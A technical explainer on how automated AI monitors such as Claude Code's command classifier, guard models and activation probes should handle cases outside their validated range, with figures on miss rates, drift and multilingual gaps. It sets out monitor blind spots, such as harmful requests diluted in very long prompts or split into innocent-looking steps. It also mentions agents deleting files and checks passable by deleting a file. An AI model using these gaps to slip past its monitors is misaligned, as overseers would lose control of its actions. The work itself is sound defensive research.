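# Default decisions for automated monitors outside their validated range

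## What a monitor's default decision is

A monitor's default decision is what the surrounding system does with a case when it cannot rely on the monitor's verdict. An automated monitor is a program that inspects an input, an output or an action and returns a verdict on it, usually "allow" or "block". Examples include spam filters and classifiers that check what an AI agent is about to do on someone's computer. No monitor returns a trustworthy verdict on every case. A case may lack a fact needed to decide it or be unlike anything in the monitor's tests, and sometimes the monitor crashes. The system must still do something with the case, so if its designers never chose a default, the code that handles errors determines it.

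Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model called Claude edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine. In the agent's "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier commands before they run. Suppose Claude issues the command `rm -rf "$VAR"`, which deletes the folder whose path is stored in the variable `$VAR`, along with everything in it, without asking for confirmation. This is routine cleanup if the path leads to a scratch folder, but it may delete years of work if the path leads to the programmer's home directory.

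Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the results of those commands, because hostile text in a file or web page could otherwise manipulate it. If a delete command uses a variable for the path, and the variable's value came only from those results, the classifier has no path to check. By default, it then blocks the delete, according to *Choose a permission mode*, a page of Anthropic's product documentation. The block lifts once the user names the exact path or Claude reissues the command with the path written out.

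Mistakes with this kind of variable have already caused people to lose files. Willison (2026) reproduced a statement in which Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. Most often, the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the home directory, at a temporary folder and had then deleted the home directory by mistake. The deletions happened mostly where the agent had full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its commands.

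A block does little harm compared with a loss of that size, since Claude can try again with the path spelled out. But the same classifier has the opposite default when nothing establishes whether a code repository is public. It doesn't block an upload for that reason alone, and applies its other rules to the content instead. So a single monitor can need different defaults for different missing facts.

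### Scores, thresholds and the validated range

Many monitors first compute a score, a number that rises with the apparent risk of the case. A threshold then turns the score into a verdict. With a threshold of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system blocks every case that scores 0.8 or more. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, the system also blocks cases that score between 0.5 and 0.8, which stops the harmful ones but raises false alarms on the harmless ones. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm only if someone has checked that about 80% of the cases with that score turn out to be harmful.

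The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls these the false-negative and false-positive rates and notes that in practice they trade off against each other. A monitor can favor flagging or allowing even when it shows no score. For example, Claude Code's classifier starts with a quick filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". This filter misses few harmful cases but raises many false alarms, so a slower reasoning stage reconsiders whatever it flags.

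Both rates come from test cases and hold for cases like those. A monitor's validated range is the set of conditions under which someone has measured its error rates and found them acceptable. Anthropic, for example, measured a false-alarm rate on 10,000 actions that the agent took for the company's own employees. The rate could well be different for a hospital's programmers, who use different servers and have different habits.

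Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) warns readers not to take the classifier's 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks as its miss rate on real traffic. Apollo Research, a British AI-safety firm, wrote the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and the miss rate on them was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Real traffic is not necessarily easier than deliberate attacks. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, Anthropic found a miss rate of 17%. Neither an ordinary appearance nor the score a case gets places it within the validated range.

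### Four situations that people confuse

The easiest case is an input within the validated range on which the monitor is confident, meaning only that the score is far from the threshold. The measured error rates apply, and the system follows the verdict without needing a default. A plain `rm -rf /`, which would try to wipe the whole disk, should be such an input for any competent monitor of shell commands.

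A monitor can also be uncertain about a case within its range, because the score is near the threshold or a decisive fact is missing. The delete with the unknown variable is an example, since the developers foresaw commands of that form and wrote a rule for them. Ambiguous permission is another common source of doubt. Anthropic found that in most of its classifier's misses, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a command that overwrites a project's shared history, but had wrongly treated a remark like "clean up the PR" as consent to it. Developers can measure this kind of doubt by collecting borderline cases and counting how many were harmful, then use the count to choose a default.

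Outside the validated range, nobody has counted the monitor's errors, so nobody knows how often its verdict is wrong. The score is no guide, because it may still be near 0 or 1. A classifier computes a score for any input in the right format, and nothing in the arithmetic moves that score towards the middle when the input is unfamiliar. A rule such as "ask a person whenever the score is between 0.4 and 0.6" therefore catches uncertain cases but can miss every out-of-range case. The system needs a separate way to detect those.

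A monitor may also give no verdict because it timed out, crashed or returned something unreadable. Anthropic lists an error message for when the classifier's model is temporarily unavailable and auto mode "cannot determine the safety" of an action. Software can easily detect a missing verdict, but how much the failure reveals about the case depends on its cause. An overloaded server fails on harmless and harmful commands alike, and a retry will often fix it. But the conversation may also be too long for the classifier to read, or a separate safety check may have refused the classifier's request, and these failures do depend on what the case contains.

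A single default would be a poor fit for borderline cases, unfamiliar inputs and outages. Blocking every borderline case may cause little disruption if only a few arrive each day, but blocking every case during an outage stops all work until the outage ends. Sending a case to a human reviewer helps more when the reviewer also gets a score with a track record, which isn't available for cases outside the monitor's validated range.

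### Verdicts and actions

A verdict is a judgement of the case, and the system's action is a separate choice. The usual terms for defaults describe the action. A fail-closed default blocks or stops the case, and a fail-open default lets it through. Which is safer depends on the use. If the power fails during a fire, an office door should unlock so that people can get out, but a vault should stay locked. Computer security has tended to favour refusal since the 1975 principle of "fail-safe defaults", but a monitor that screens emergency calls can do the most harm by blocking one.

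A monitor may also abstain, which means that it returns "cannot decide" and leaves the case to a fallback, which may be a person, a slower model or a fixed rule. Abstaining still leaves a choice between open and closed, because the command either waits or runs while the fallback decides, and the fallback may never answer. Abstention also makes error rates hard to interpret without coverage, the share of submitted cases on which the monitor gives its own verdict. A monitor that abstains on every difficult case can have an excellent miss rate on the few that remain. Defaults for missing or doubtful verdicts don't apply to unmonitored actions, which never go to the monitor. Claude Code, for example, lets file reads and most edits inside the project folder run without a call to the classifier.

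The messages that Claude Code shows under a blocked command illustrate the difference between verdict and action. According to Anthropic, "Denied by auto mode classifier" means that the classifier judged the command unsafe, and the user can then say that the command is intended or add an exception. A line that begins "Not run" and reports that the check "had no usable answer" means that Claude Code blocked the command without a verdict. The two cases need different remedies, because an exception to the rules will not fix a classifier that returned an unreadable reply.

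Claude Code fails open in at least one case. Claude can delegate work to a helper agent, and the classifier reviews what the helper did before its results come back. If a separate safety check blocks that review, Claude Code returns the results anyway, with a warning that they are unreviewed and untrusted.

### "Nothing found" and "could not look"

A monitor that can only allow or block cannot report that it never examined the case. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for agent harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent and decides when its task is finished. An independent checker, called the "gate", reads the work and returns PASS if the stated condition holds or REJECT if it fails. It returns INCAPACITY if it could not make a judgment.

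Their example is an agent that must produce a data file in JSON, a common text format. If the agent's file is malformed, the gate cannot parse it and should return REJECT, because the agent can repair the file once it is told what is wrong. If the malformed file is instead the gate's own reference data, which the agent may not touch, the error at the point of failure is identical, but no further attempt by the agent can help, and the run should stop with INCAPACITY. The right verdict depends on who was responsible for the file, which the error does not show. The task's author records this before the run, in a list of files that the agent may not write.

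Bhardwaj and colleagues permit INCAPACITY only when the call to the gate is malformed or a file from the protected list is missing or unreadable. An empty piece of work does not qualify, because "there was nothing to check" is an answer about the work.

They had learned this from their own code, where 24 checkers reported that they could not judge the agent's work when it was empty or malformed. This stopped runs even though the agent could have fixed the problem. It also distorted their measurements, which was harder to notice. When they tested the checkers on 233 deliberately damaged pieces of work, 84 were recorded as "not judged" and left out of the error rate, which looked perfect because the hard cases were missing.

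The opposite mistake is to report a pass without having looked. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their shipped catalogue that would pass if the thing being inspected were missing, so an agent could pass them by deleting the file. Another checker, written to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from its own list of genuine ones. An invented case from an unknown series of law reports didn't match the pattern, so the checker returned PASS on an out-of-range case it had never examined.

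The evidence comes from one group's own catalogue, in which the gates are fixed rules. The proof that exactly one of the three verdicts always applies also assumes that the gate finishes on every input. A learned monitor can hang or return a middling score, so it must also handle time-outs and uncertainty. The test of responsibility still applies to learned monitors. If Claude wrote `rm -rf "$VAR"`, a block with an explanation is useful because Claude can rewrite the command, but rewriting it won't help if the classifier's server is down.

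### What a flag is worth

Even a verdict in range means less than its error rates suggest until one knows the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful cases, a miss rate of 10%, and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million cases:

| | 1 case in 100 is harmful | 1 case in 10,000 is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful cases | 10,000 | 100 |
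| Harmful cases flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 48% | about 0.9% |
| Harmful cases missed | 1,000 | 10 |

The general formula, with *c* for the catch rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, is

share of flags that are right = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The monitor is the same in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90, the ratio of the monitor's 90% detection rate to its 1% false-alarm rate. Odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99, nearly even, while odds of 1 to 9,999 become only about 1 to 111. Blocking every flagged case in the right-hand column stops 9,999 harmless cases to catch 90 harmful ones. That may still be worthwhile if each harmful case would destroy a company's data and each false alarm requires one more attempt. A test set of only attacks can't show whether blocking is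 worthwhile, because it contains no harmless cases and so produces no false alarms.

Nobody has measured the 90% or 1% figures outside the monitor's validated range, so the calculation can't rely on them there. The base rate may also differ, since unfamiliar cases could be harmful more often than familiar ones. If the monitor crashes, there is no flag to interpret, and the only information left is the base rate among the cases that make it crash.

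Anyone who puts a monitor into service must therefore decide whether its default should be to let a case through or to stop it. They must also decide when the default applies, because the monitor's own score will not always show that its verdict is unreliable.

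## Measuring where the monitor works and how it errs beyond that range

A default for out-of-range cases needs a written description of the range, so that people can tell which cases it applies to. Engineers who build automated cars call this description the operational design domain. It lists the conditions they designed the driving system for, such as motorways in daylight, below a given speed and without snow. The default outside those conditions is that the human driver must take over or the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

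The requirement for a monitor is stricter. A manufacturer can design a car for heavy rain and find out later how well it drives there, but a monitor's validated range includes only conditions under which it has already passed its tests. For a monitor that checks a coding agent's commands, the written range might look like this (a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one):

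| Condition | Example of an entry | Example of a case outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of harm | deleted files, leaked passwords | an unwanted payment |
| Language and script | English, Spanish | Hindi in Latin letters |
| Input length | up to 10,000 tokens | a whole code repository |
| Type of action | shell commands | clicks in a web browser |
| Monitored model | name, version, standing instructions, test date | the next release |
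| The model's tools | terminal, file editor | an e-mail account |
| Monitor | version, instructions, threshold, test date | the same monitor with a new threshold |

The rows apply in combination. Tests on short Spanish inputs and on long English ones leave long Spanish inputs outside the range.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* states its scope clearly. The firm compared guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a text is harmful, on 7,232 text prompts from three public datasets. It did so in partnership with NVIDIA, some of whose models were in the comparison. It scored only the prompts and left the assistant's reply empty, so the results can't support claims about replies, images or an agent's commands. However, 5,083 of the prompts came from a dataset in which only about 7% are toxic, so that dataset provides roughly 360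 cases for estimating how often a guard model misses toxic prompts.

### How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose a monitor misses a share *p* of harmful cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent harmful test cases without a single miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

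If a monitor misses none of *n* harmful cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 cases and 10% for 30. A perfect score on 30 cases proves little, because a monitor that misses one harmful case in ten would still achieve it about 4% of the time.

Only the harmful cases count towards this bound. A test with 10,000 harmless cases and 30 harmful ones provides plenty of data on false alarms but very little on misses. When there are misses, a Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty around a measured share, replaces the zero-miss bound. Anthropic's 17% miss rate on 52 real overreaching actions corresponds to nine misses, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%.

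The number of cases needed grows quickly because each part of the range needs its own. Three languages, four kinds of harm and three input lengths make 36 combinations, and 300 harmful cases for each would come to 10,800. A team without that many cases can accept looser bounds or specify a smaller range. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) calculated how many cases are needed to compare languages. If the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language with an error rate 10 percentage points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per language.

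Small tests can also show differences that don't exist. Sabadin and colleagues simulated tests of ten languages, each with 100 cases and a true error rate of 10%, and found an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst measured rates. A developer who sees such a gap and drops the language with the highest measured error rate from the validated range may be reacting to noise.

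All these formulas assume independent cases, but test sets often break that assumption. The public hate-speech tests that Sabadin and colleagues used have about 140 implicitly hateful statements per language, built from only about 20 sentence templates. A monitor that fails on one statement will probably fail on others from the same template. As a result, chance alone would produce gaps about 1.7 times as large as it would with independent cases. Adding another thousand variants of the same templates would barely reduce them.

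Wrong labels can also make a monitor appear to miss harmful prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an account of a guard model by its developers, lists benchmark prompts officially labelled "harmful" that include "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". A monitor that sensibly allows both is scored as missing two harmful prompts. Developers have an interest in finding such errors in a benchmark on which they score badly, but these labels are hard to defend. Someone should read the apparent misses before anyone lowers a threshold because of them.

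### When a change in the monitored model ends the validation

The monitor may stay the same while the model it watches changes. The effect of such a change is easiest to measure with activation probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text, rather than the text itself.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold so that it would flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the underlying model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of publicly available models, two of them with two sets of prompts, for 18 comparisons in total.

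The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the raw version of the model Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions. After that update, the probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%, because scores had generally risen.

In one comparison, between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the instruction-following Mistral-7B, the false-alarm rate instead fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. An operator who relied on complaints would have noticed only a drop in complaints. The other seven comparisons stayed within a factor of two. Most of the large changes came from turning a raw model into an assistant, though Shire and Kim caution that those comparisons also used different data and input formats.

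Developers often report a classifier's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Anyone relying on it here would have missed all this, because it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. Raising every score by the same amount pushes harmless prompts over the threshold but keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same.

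Operators can do a better check with little effort by keeping the harmless prompts that set the threshold, running them through the new model, and estimating the new false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of the scores. Across the model layers that Shire and Kim examined, this check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others. It needs no harmful examples, but without them it can't estimate the new miss rate.

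A probe should no longer count as validated after any change to the monitored model's weights or to the text that surrounds the user's words, until someone repeats the measurements. Some of the updates that Shire and Kim studied also altered the model's default instructions, which changes the internal activity that the probe reads. Further training can have a similar effect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study that uses probe scores to guide a model's training, warns that the score of a frozen probe can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists. This drift makes the probe more likely to miss that behaviour.

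A monitor that reads only text is less affected by a change of model. If it checks what users type, its measured rates may still hold, as long as users keep typing the same sort of thing. But if it checks the model's replies or actions, a new model changes its inputs. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models performed poorly on replies from different models. The validation also doesn't cover actions that new tools make possible, since no earlier test included them.

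The operator may not hear about a change to the model, because providers update their models under unchanged names, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which covers audits of models that customers reach through a provider, separates two cases. In "version drift" the provider changes how it delivers the same model, and in "product drift" it replaces or removes the model. An unchanged name may lead a customer to assume that nothing has changed since the test, but a customer who recorded the test date can at least ask what has happened since then.

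*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set drawn from shifted conditions. The fixed set gives a simple measure of change between version *t* and the next:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answer, abstain or escalate. If 12 of 1,000 outcomes change, *D* is 1.2%, and someone can read those 12. The changes may be improvements. But an update that fixes six misses and creates six others leaves the miss rate where it was, and *D* still brings all 12 to light.

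### Why the score gives no warning

The simplest kind of learned classifier shows why an unfamiliar case can still score near 0 or 1. It represents each case as a list of numbers *x*, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*·*x* + *b*.

The function 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) then maps *s* to a number between 0 and 1, which people read as a probability of harm. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until harmful examples mostly score high and harmless ones low. It does not correct the scores of inputs that resemble none of the examples.

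Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a factor α can move it away from the training data. If *w*·*x* is 2 and *b* is −1, the original input has *s* = 1 and a score of 0.73. At α = 3, *s* is 5 and the score is 0.993. At α = 10, *s* is 19 and the score differs from 1 by less than one part in a hundred million. The classifier becomes much more confident as the input becomes less like its training data. If *w*·*x* had been −2, the score would have gone to 0 just as quickly.

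Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a large family of neural networks can approach 100% on inputs far from the training data. These networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay switched on, the whole network amounts to one weighted sum, so it divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. An input that moves outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score of each class changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit, and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%.

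Hein and colleagues concluded that adjusting the finished score can't solve the problem. The usual treatment for overconfidence is to divide all scores by a constant, but an input further out will still reach the same confidence. Rejecting low-confidence cases doesn't help either, because these inputs get high confidence scores. The remedy has to change the classifier or its training. For example, a classifier that scores by distance from its training examples approaches even odds as an input gets further from all of them, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that becomes the prediction for such inputs.

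The theorem assumes inputs that can grow without bound, which limits how well it applies to today's monitors. Hein and colleagues note that pixel brightness is bounded. Language models also rescale their internal values during computation, so no text is infinitely far from the training data. The proof therefore doesn't estimate how often a guard model is confidently wrong, but it does rule out treating a high score as a sign that the input is familiar.

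If a monitor's designers don't choose a default for inputs outside its validated range, its old weights set one by determining which side of the threshold each input's score falls on. The monitor then fails open on unfamiliar inputs that score low and fails closed on those that score high.

A monitor's errors outside its validated range can be arbitrary. Sabadin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5 on harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult in order to object to it. The typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. Portuguese was not among the classifier's listed training languages, but that doesn't by itself explain the high scores. Dutch and Polish weren't listed either, and the classifier flagged 39% and 41% of the harmless statements in those languages, compared with 52% in English.

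Guard models built on language models are not reliably better calibrated, so their stated confidence may not match how often they are right. The 2024 calibration study tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks and found them overconfident. Newer models have replaced many of those nine, so the finding is a reason to measure a current model's calibration, not an estimate of it.

### Longer inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which probes erred in both directions. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts. The researchers then tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful or harmless request sat next to or between whole code repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000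 tokens.

A probe computes a result for every token and must combine these results into one score. The table compares several ways of doing this and also includes a small Gemini model prompted to act as a classifier. The false alarms are on ordinary coding requests.

| Monitor | Misses, short | Misses, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
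| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 sets of weights | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The plain average dilutes high scores in long prompts. A harmful request of 200 tokens makes up about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt, so even an extreme score on those tokens hardly moves the mean. Taking the highest score avoids this, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold and the tokens are treated as independent, a harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens would trigger the probe about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

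On short prompts, the plain-average and highest-token probes perform fairly similarly, with miss rates of 14% and 10% and the same false-alarm rate. On long prompts, the plain-average probe misses almost every attack, while the highest-token probe blocks most legitimate work. An operator could not have predicted from the short-prompt results which probe would fail in which way. Among designs that take a maximum, false-alarm rates on long prompts ranged from under 2% to 82%.

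Two remedies worked in this test. The window averages over ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result, so a single odd token counts for less and a short harmful passage still stands out. Including long prompts in the training also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The instructed Gemini model also went from missing 11% of attacks to missing 55%, so using a language model to read the text does not guarantee avoiding the same problem.

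### New kinds of harm

In the available tests, monitors seem to handle a new topic more easily than a new form of input. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers removed certain harm topics from a guard model's training data and then tested whether it would recognise prompts on those topics as unsafe. On three of four topics, the model did about as well as when it had trained on them. On copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%, and it erred toward missing violations. The paper calls this reasonable for an unseen topic, but an operator relying on the monitor to stop copyright violations would let more than a third of them through.

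The results are much worse when the harm lies in a sequence of steps. *AgentHazard* (2026), a test set for agents that operate a computer, divides harmful tasks into steps that each look innocent. The guard models tested on it read descriptions of the steps but did not observe the agent at work. No guard model detected more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. Given all the steps, the best one, Llama-Guard-3-8B, detected 27%, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard detected between 15% and 17%.

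Size made almost no difference here, even though the largest Qwen3Guard has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. *AgentHazard* suggests that the training data may be responsible instead. That fits the copyright result, since a guard model that has learned to judge individual messages may apply that skill to a new topic but still have no practice at recognizing when harmless-looking steps add up to harm. Detection rates don't show how often the models raise false alarms, so these figures don't fully measure how the models behave on agent tasks.

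### Other languages

Sabadin and colleagues measured how often three guard models flagged harmless statements and missed hateful ones in eleven languages. The harmless statements resembled hate speech, and the hateful ones contained no slurs or open insults. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless statements flagged and the second is the share of hateful statements missed.

| Guard model | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
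| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard, small (0.6B) | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger (8B) | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 0.7% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The comparison between languages is more informative than the absolute figures, which are too pessimistic for ordinary traffic because the harmless statements were written to resemble hateful ones. Developers also built the models to judge requests to a chatbot, so hate-speech moderation is a new setting for them. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, which develops detection systems of the kind their paper argues for, but they used public test sets and released the results for each case.

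In Hindi, the errors shift towards misses, and each model has its lowest false-alarm rate. A report on false alarms alone would make Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group. Although PolyGuard's training covered Arabic, it has more false alarms in Arabic than in any other language, and more misses than in any language except Hindi. The larger Qwen3Guard separates hateful from harmless statements better than the small one in most languages, but hardly any better in Arabic and no better in Hindi.

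*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found smaller gaps when it tested language models' own safeguards. Human reviewers decided which responses were acceptable, and the safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests models against policies grounded in African cultures, PolyGuard had its highest miss rate in English, even though it missed almost nothing in English in Sabadin and colleagues' test. The task can matter as much as the language, so an operator shouldn't assume from the language alone that a monitor will do better or worse.

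Raw error counts can also mislead about whether a monitor leans toward false alarms or misses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model for 17 languages that made 1,482 false alarms and 360 misses on 29,053 responses. Only 16.6% of the responses were harmful, so the model missed about 7.5% of roughly 4,800 harmful responses and falsely flagged about 6.1% of roughly 24,200 harmless ones. Its developers conclude that it over-flags more than it misses and say the base rate explains part of this, but the base rate explains all of it.

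The average also combines very different miss rates, 22.2% in Hindi and 4.6% in English. Even these results may overstate the model's performance, because the developers had used its failures on this benchmark to generate more training data.

### Correcting misses and correcting false alarms

False alarms are easier to notice than misses, because blocked users complain and the number of flags rises. A miss looks like a correct decision to allow a harmless case, so the operator has to test for misses by running known harmful cases through the monitor under the new conditions.

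False alarms and misses also need different remedies. If a monitor flags too much, a second, more careful check of the flagged cases can release the harmless ones, as the slower reasoning stage in Claude Code's classifier does. That check can't catch misses, because it receives only flagged cases. Kramár and colleagues' combined system has a similar gap. It sends a case to a larger model when the probe's score falls between two thresholds, but an attack that a plain average has diluted can score below both. The system has to identify such cases by something other than the score, and one simple option is to use the limits in the written range. If the range ends at 10,000 tokens, the system can measure the input's length and send anything longer to a different monitor, or apply the default.

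Moving the threshold can correct either kind of drift if the monitor still scores harmful cases above harmless ones. The false-alarm rate had at least doubled in eight of Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, and recalibrating the threshold on harmless prompts brought it back to its target in all nine. The Mistral update that halved detection left the ranking nearly intact, so a lower threshold should recover many of the lost detections. The new threshold should apply only to the condition that needs it. Raising the threshold everywhere because of false alarms in Portuguese would let more hate through in French.

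Changing the threshold does not help when a monitor can barely rank hateful statements above harmless ones. For Hindi in Latin letters, all three guard models had an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Lowering the threshold would catch more hateful statements but also flag harmless ones at nearly the same rate. Hindi in Latin letters belongs outside the validated range until the developers train the model on suitable Hindi examples and test it again.

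## Detecting that a case lies outside the range

A written range only helps if the system can tell which cases fall outside it. An ordinary program can check some of the conditions before the monitor runs. It can count tokens to determine whether an input is too long, and look up whether anyone has tested the monitor on a given tool. But no simple rule can determine whether a prompt resembles the ones in the test set, so this check needs a statistical detector, a separate program that computes how unusual a case is and flags it beyond some threshold.

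### Checks that need no learning

Checks on length and tools can be exact. A tool check should compare each tool with a list of tested tools rather than a list of dangerous ones, so that a newly installed tool counts as out of range from its first use.

A program can find unresolved variables by reading the command and checking whether the text that the monitor receives includes a value for each variable. A command with a missing value, such as `rm -rf "$VAR"`, is out of range unless the developers have tested the monitor on such commands. Any command that the program can't parse is also out of range.

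A text's language is harder to check than its script. A program can identify the script from the characters alone, but Hindi written in Latin letters passes a test for Latin script. Identifying the language usually requires another learned classifier, which has its own error rates and may do badly on short texts.

One advantage of a simple check is that developers can estimate what share of out-of-scope uses it catches. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives the example of a car component intended for use in Germany. If half of all out-of-scope uses happen abroad and the system detects 99% of those, it catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses, even with no other check. According to the same paper, developers can't justify such a figure for a learned detector because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside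 the scope. They can measure only its false alarms and its performance on the examples they happen to have.

### Missing evidence

A monitor that judges finished work, often called a verifier, may receive a correctly formatted record that contains nothing relevant. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, tested a verifier that abstains when this happens. The verifier looked for planted faults in a simulated agent that chose actions as demand and stock levels changed. The agent, which was not a language model, had a policy with 24 parts, and the verifier examined each part at three levels of demand, for 72 combinations.

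Before looking for a fault, the verifier checked whether the agent had used that part of its policy often enough. It required a count of at least 12 in at least 14 of 15 batches of fault-free runs. Of the 72 combinations, 55 passed, and the verifier abstained on the other 17. A second check rejected one more combination. It required enough evidence from both the fault-free and current runs within the same batch, because two large totals could come from different batches and not be comparable.

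Among the 20 parts with enough evidence, the verifier never reported a fault that wasn't there. But with so few parts, the upper 95% bound on the rate of such reports is 13.9%, using the same formula as for a monitor with no misses. The experiment also shows that the size of a change doesn't reliably predict whether a verifier can detect it. A fault could alter many settings that the agent rarely used and leave almost no trace in the records.

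*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a stricter rule on evidence. Its verifier must cite at least one checked piece of evidence before it can propose "met" or "unmet" for a requirement, and a requirement about "all" or "every" item needs evidence covering the whole set. There is no third verdict, and a requirement still undecided when the budget runs out is marked "unmet". This prevents unearned passes, but an "unmet" verdict can then mean either that the work failed or that the verifier couldn't judge it.

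### Detectors that use the monitor's output

When no explicit rule applies, developers turn to what researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The distribution is the population from which the training or calibration cases come. The simplest detectors reuse numbers that the monitor has already computed. A classifier typically calculates a raw score *z*ₖ for each class *k*, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and converts these scores into probabilities:

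*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

The maximum-class-probability detector flags a case if the monitor's highest class probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) tested it as a baseline but warned that this probability, taken alone, is a misleading measure of confidence. The probability reflects how sure the monitor is about which of the known classes to choose. With two classes, the detector flags only scores near 0.5, so it misses unfamiliar cases that score near 0 or 1.

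*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset. With each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of cases from that dataset, the detectors also accepted over 95% of cases from a second dataset and over 92% from a third. Flagging 5% of cases at random would have worked about as well.

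The detector can also flag familiar cases. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show objects from several classes at once. The predictions of a classifier trained on ImageNet are rightly uncertain for these photographs, and Li and colleagues found that detectors based on this uncertainty could barely tell them from images outside the collection. A guard model might have the same problem with a remark that could be either a joke or a threat, even if its tests included many such remarks.

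The energy score uses the same raw scores but preserves information that the probabilities lose:

*E* = −*T* log Σₖ e^(*z*ₖ/*T*).

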